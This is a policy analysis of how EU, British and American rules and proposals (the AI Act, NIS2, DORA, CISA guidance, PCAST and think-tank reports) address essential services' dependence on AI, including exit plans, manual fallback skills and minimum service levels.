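The main EU, British and American rules on essential services do not require anyone to stay in practice at working without AI. The strictest duties to test recovery and plan an exit from a supplier apply to European banks, not to hospitals, food companies or factories. Several American proposals take other approaches, such as setting a minimum level of service that must continue through any failure.

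Five questions show how well a rule protects against dependence on AI:

1. Must operators know where they depend on AI?
2. Must they keep a way to work without it?
3. Must they keep the necessary skills in practice?
4. Must they test their recovery?
5. Must they plan how to leave the supplier?

A rule that covers only one of these can leave a service very vulnerable. For example, a hospital that lists every AI tool it uses knows what it would lose if they failed, but can do little about it if it employs too few radiologists.

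### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places heavy duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk uses are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include ordering and scheduling systems like those whose loss stopped plants at JLR and Asahi. The Act also exempts AI used solely for military purposes.

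Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Article 15 requires the systems to withstand errors and faults. Developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but the Act does not require them to.

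Staff who can switch an AI off may still be unable to manage without it, so a stop button does not provide a fallback. Supervising an AI takes some of the same knowledge as doing its job, but the Act does not require supervisors to practise the job.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for critical infrastructure, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. Legislators said they amended the Act because late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than they expected.

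The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to improve performance, efficiency, convenience or automation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that courts use them to interpret the articles.

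People can come to depend on a system even if its maker didn't intend it. For example, a grid operator that has scrapped its older control software depends on its AI, even if it bought the AI only to save money. The 2024 definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people or property. A lot will depend on how far regulators still treat such systems as high-risk.

The amendment also softens employers' duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning. In both versions, the training covers using AI but not managing without it.

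### Two EU laws on continuity

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals more directly with keeping services going, though it is not specifically about AI. It covers the eleven sectors listed earlier. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name the organisations whose services matter most. Each organisation then has about nine months to assess its risks, including its reliance on other sectors. Organisations must also take measures to limit disruption and recover from it, and consider alternative supply chains, staff training and exercises.

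The directive leaves cybersecurity to another law, NIS2, which covers many more companies, including food businesses and makers of cars, machinery and medical devices. NIS2 requires them to have backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, to consider the security of their direct suppliers, and to assess whether their own cybersecurity measures work.

Neither law treats AI separately, so a company could comply with both without working out what it would do if it lost access to its AI. NIS2 probably covers a supplier's withdrawal of an AI system, because the withdrawal makes a digital service unavailable. It is less clear whether NIS2 covers silent failures. If a forecasting model gradually becomes less accurate until a wholesaler orders too little food, the service is still running and nobody has tampered with it.

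Both laws also exempt public bodies that work mainly in defence, so Europe's armed forces fall largely outside all three EU laws. Yet the best-documented case of a state struggling to give up an AI model is a military one, the Pentagon's seven-month replacement of Claude.

### Exit plans for banks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of digital services. An AI model that a bank rents from a supplier would generally count as one. A bank has to:

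- keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and identify the work that depends on them;
- test its continuity plans at least once a year;
- write and test an exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function, including how it would move the work to another supplier or do it in-house;
- agree a transition period with the supplier of such a service, during which the service continues.

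Writing an exit plan can reveal a problem before it does harm. Suppose a bank needs nine months to move its fraud detection to another model, but its supplier must continue the service for only six months after the contract ends. The bank would be without the tool for three months, so it needs a faster way to switch, a longer transition period or enough staff to check suspicious payments by hand.

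A transition period is much less useful if a government orders the cut-off, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Rules from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority then apply directly to that supplier. It must map the people, technology and other companies behind its services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and prepare to end a service in an orderly way. The rules have been in force since January 2025 and bind only designated companies.

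Supervising the supplier makes sense when many firms share it. If 200 banks rent the same model, all 200 exit plans might name the same alternative supplier, which could not take on 200 new customers in a week. Each plan would look sound on its own, so only a regulator that compared them would see the problem.

### What the American guidance advises

The guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology is voluntary, but it addresses all five questions to some degree. The agencies advise operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and anything that relies on them, to set thresholds at which a process returns to control without AI, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency plans. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

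To counter the loss of manual skills, the agencies mainly recommend training that keeps operators competent while they work with AI. For example, operators can learn to check its output against a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or against what they see and hear. This would be especially useful in a silent failure. But the guidance does not set an amount of manual practice or recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off.

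The table compares the six sets of rules. "No" means that a rule contains no specific duty of that kind.

| Rule | Know where you depend on AI | Keep a way to work without it | Keep skills in practice | Test recovery | Plan an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Partly, through registration | No, backups are optional | No | No | No |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Partly, but AI is not singled out | In general terms | No | Must consider exercises | Partly, through alternative supply chains |
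| NIS2 | Partly, but AI is not singled out | In general terms | No | Partly | No |
| DORA (finance only) | Yes, for services from suppliers | Yes | No | Yes, every year | Yes, for important functions |
| UK critical third parties (finance only) | Supplier maps its own services | Supplier plans its own recovery | No | Yes, by the supplier | Supplier prepares for it |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Advised | Advised | Advised, with no set amount | Partly advised | Partly advised |

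DORA does best, but a bank can comply by planning to switch to another company's AI, without keeping any staff who could do the work themselves. That may be reasonable for fraud detection, because people could never check millions of payments a day. The same rule would be riskier for a hospital, where people could do much of the work if they stayed in practice.

### A minimum level of service

*Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), recommends that each sector set "minimum viable delivery objectives" based on what the public needs. Under these objectives, no more than X people would go without a service for more than Y days. Sectors would also limit the damage that any single failure could do. The proposal covers all infrastructure that relies on computers, and it would suit AI well because the objectives are the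 same whatever causes the failure.

A numerical objective makes a vague duty to be prepared specific enough for managers to budget for. Suppose a region decides that no more than 50,000 people should go without running water for more than two days. An AI failure cuts off 400,000 people, and crews can reconnect 100,000 a day by hand, so 200,000 still have no water after two days. To meet the objective, crews would have to reconnect 175,000 people a day. The water company therefore needs 75% more crews or an older control system that can take over part of the network.

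The region would need a second, stricter limit for long disruptions, because a failure that left 40,000 people without water for a month would still meet this objective. The objective would also not cover many silent failures, such as an AI letting contaminated water through, because nobody would be without running water.

PCAST also explains how reinforcing a system can make people more dependent on it. After a failure, organisations usually strengthen the part that broke. People then trust that part more and connect more things to it, so its next failure does greater harm. In January 2023, the US system that sends safety notices to pilots failed and delayed about 9,000 flights, because pilots could not take off without the notices. PCAST argues that another way of delivering the notices would have let the flights leave, however unreliable the main system was.

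The proposal relies more on openness than on compulsion. Companies would volunteer their stress-test results to the federal agency responsible for their sector, and the public would see how the sector as a whole performed. A company with poor results would have little reason to take part. PCAST partly recognised this, since it wanted CISA to seek a law requiring more public disclosure.

The US government does not seem to have adopted the objectives. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 took up a related idea, a list of the organisations most important to national services. The next administration ordered a review of that policy in March 2025. That administration had already dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer failures and which PCAST wanted to strengthen.

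British banks already work to a similar standard. Regulators require them to set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and since March 2025 banks have had to be able to stay within it. The idea is therefore practical, at least in an industry with large companies and powerful regulators, though a small rural water company would find it harder.

### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

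Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, applies four criteria that CISA proposed. The sector must provide a common function, its disruption must do serious national harm, existing rules must be inadequate, and coordination between companies and government must offer a real benefit. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, makers of AI chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

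Designation would give the sector a lead agency and formal ways to coordinate with the government. ARI also wants Congress to let the government set minimum security standards. ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, in which 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week, to show how far the government relies on AI. Because the survey measured only use, a better example of dependence is Maven, which the Pentagon made a formal long-term programme in 2026.

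SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. ARI prefers CISA for cybersecurity. The new sector would also overlap with energy, communications and information technology. For example, ARI would count a power plant on a data centre's site as part of the AI sector, so the plant's operator might have to deal with two agencies.

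Designation would mainly make AI suppliers harder to attack, but would not help their customers manage without them. Suppose it lowers a hospital's yearly chance of losing its AI from 10% to 5%. If managers then feel safe enough to cut backup staff, and a loss would do twice as much harm as a result, the expected yearly harm is unchanged and each failure is worse. PCAST described this effect. Designation would also do little about withdrawals that the US government orders, such as the Pentagon's ban on Claude.

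### Emergency orders and 48 hours of manual work

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, focuses on the government's readiness. It recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks and funding it adequately. It also recommends contingency plans, reviews after each serious incident, and regular exercises in which agencies and AI companies rehearse a crisis. Its definition of an AI incident would include AI failures that endanger infrastructure, as well as attacks that target or use AI.

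The CNAS report describes an emergency power that would be hard to use on an indispensable system. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act against an urgent security threat. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect one company's remote-access software. If investigators found a dangerous flaw in an AI model, CISA could presumably order agencies to switch it off just as quickly. An agency that needed two months to replace the model would then have to stop a public service or leave a dangerous system running. The power does not cover military systems, and it covers private companies only when they run systems for the government.

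The OT Cyber Coalition, a group of companies that sell security for operational technology, focuses more on infrastructure operators. Its report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic cybersecurity, AI tools for defence, and resilience during disruption. They include protecting old equipment that can't receive security updates and improving cybersecurity funding for operators with few resources, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

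The coalition cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The survey covered industrial systems in general, not AI, and relied on respondents' judgements of their own organisations. Some of the other 85% could presumably run a reduced service for longer. But outages can last much longer than 48 hours. Norsk Hydro had to work without most of its normal computers for six to eight weeks.

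Security chiefs were more confident than engineers that their industrial systems would survive a cyberattack, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). A regulator that surveys head offices may therefore get overly optimistic answers. It would learn more by asking the people who would have to run the plant after an attack, or by watching them try to do so in a drill.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that the US needs to act soon. They compare AI with the internet, which has exposed utilities to attacks since they began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They therefore want infrastructure operators to start now to apply established methods for making technology resilient,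 before changes become too expensive.

This fits the earlier example of the benefits office, where every five years of waiting made the AI much harder to give up. The comparison with the internet is also apt, because utilities gained a lot from going online but would have saved money by building in better security from the start.

### Would new rules slow useful AI?

Many American officials see delay as the greater danger. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memorandum, which ARI quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

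Delaying the use of AI can also do harm. For example, a breast-screening service barred from using AI would miss extra cancers like those AI helped to find in the Swedish trial. Compliance costs are also hardest on small organisations. If compliance costs every company €50,000, a small water company that saves €20,000 a year by using AI needs two and a half years to earn that back, while a company that saves €2 million a year needs about nine days.

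These objections are strongest against rules that an operator must satisfy before it can use AI. Requiring an operator to keep a list of its AI tools, or to switch one off for a day each year, doesn't delay its use of AI, though it does take staff time. A government could limit this burden by applying such duties only to services that many people rely on and can't get elsewhere. Company size would be a poor guide, since a small water company may be a town's only supplier.

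Egan and colleagues argue that preparing for AI disasters protects innovation, because a badly handled disaster could hold back AI just as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. Pendleton and colleagues add that the current boom in AI investment is strong enough to bear the cost of resilience measures. If they are right, those measures would be harder to pay for after a slump.

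The EU's postponement is still a warning to anyone drafting such rules that companies can't easily comply with a duty until someone has written standards that explain how. This could be a particular problem for factories and utilities because, as the guidance from CISA and its partners notes, international AI standards are mostly for ordinary computer systems. A simple duty, such as running a plant for a day without its AI and recording what happened, would need much less technical groundwork than a certificate that the AI is safe.

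### Who would pay for human skills?

Little of the money in these proposals is for helping workers stay able to do their jobs without AI. PCAST wants universities to teach engineers how computer failures affect physical systems, and wants accreditation standards for engineering degrees to include the subject. That could help future engineers design equipment that fails safely, but it would not keep experienced operators in practice. The CNAS report recommends funding for technical experts in the federal government, and the OT Cyber Coalition seeks funding for cybersecurity. None of this money is meant to pay for radiologists to read scans without AI or for control rooms to run manually for a day.

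Employers have too little reason to pay for practice, because the public bears much of the harm when a service stops. In the earlier cost example, practice cost €1 million a year and saved an expected €1.16 million, assuming a 10% annual chance of a 30-day outage. An operator that bears only a quarter of the losses would save an expected €290,000, so it will not spend the €1 million even though society as a whole would save more than that.

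A government could pay part of the cost of practice days, or require them and let companies recover the expense through their prices. PCAST suggests that CISA work with the local commissions that oversee water and electricity companies to make sure the companies invest enough in resilience. Those commissions could count practice days as part of that investment, just as they might count a spare transformer. Customers would pay slightly more each month, and service would return sooner after a failure.

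European regulators might not need new legislation to start testing whether organisations can work without AI. Critical organisations already have to consider exercises, and banks have to test their continuity plans every year. A regulator could ask for one of those tests to be run without the AI or a substitute model, so that staff have to do the work themselves.
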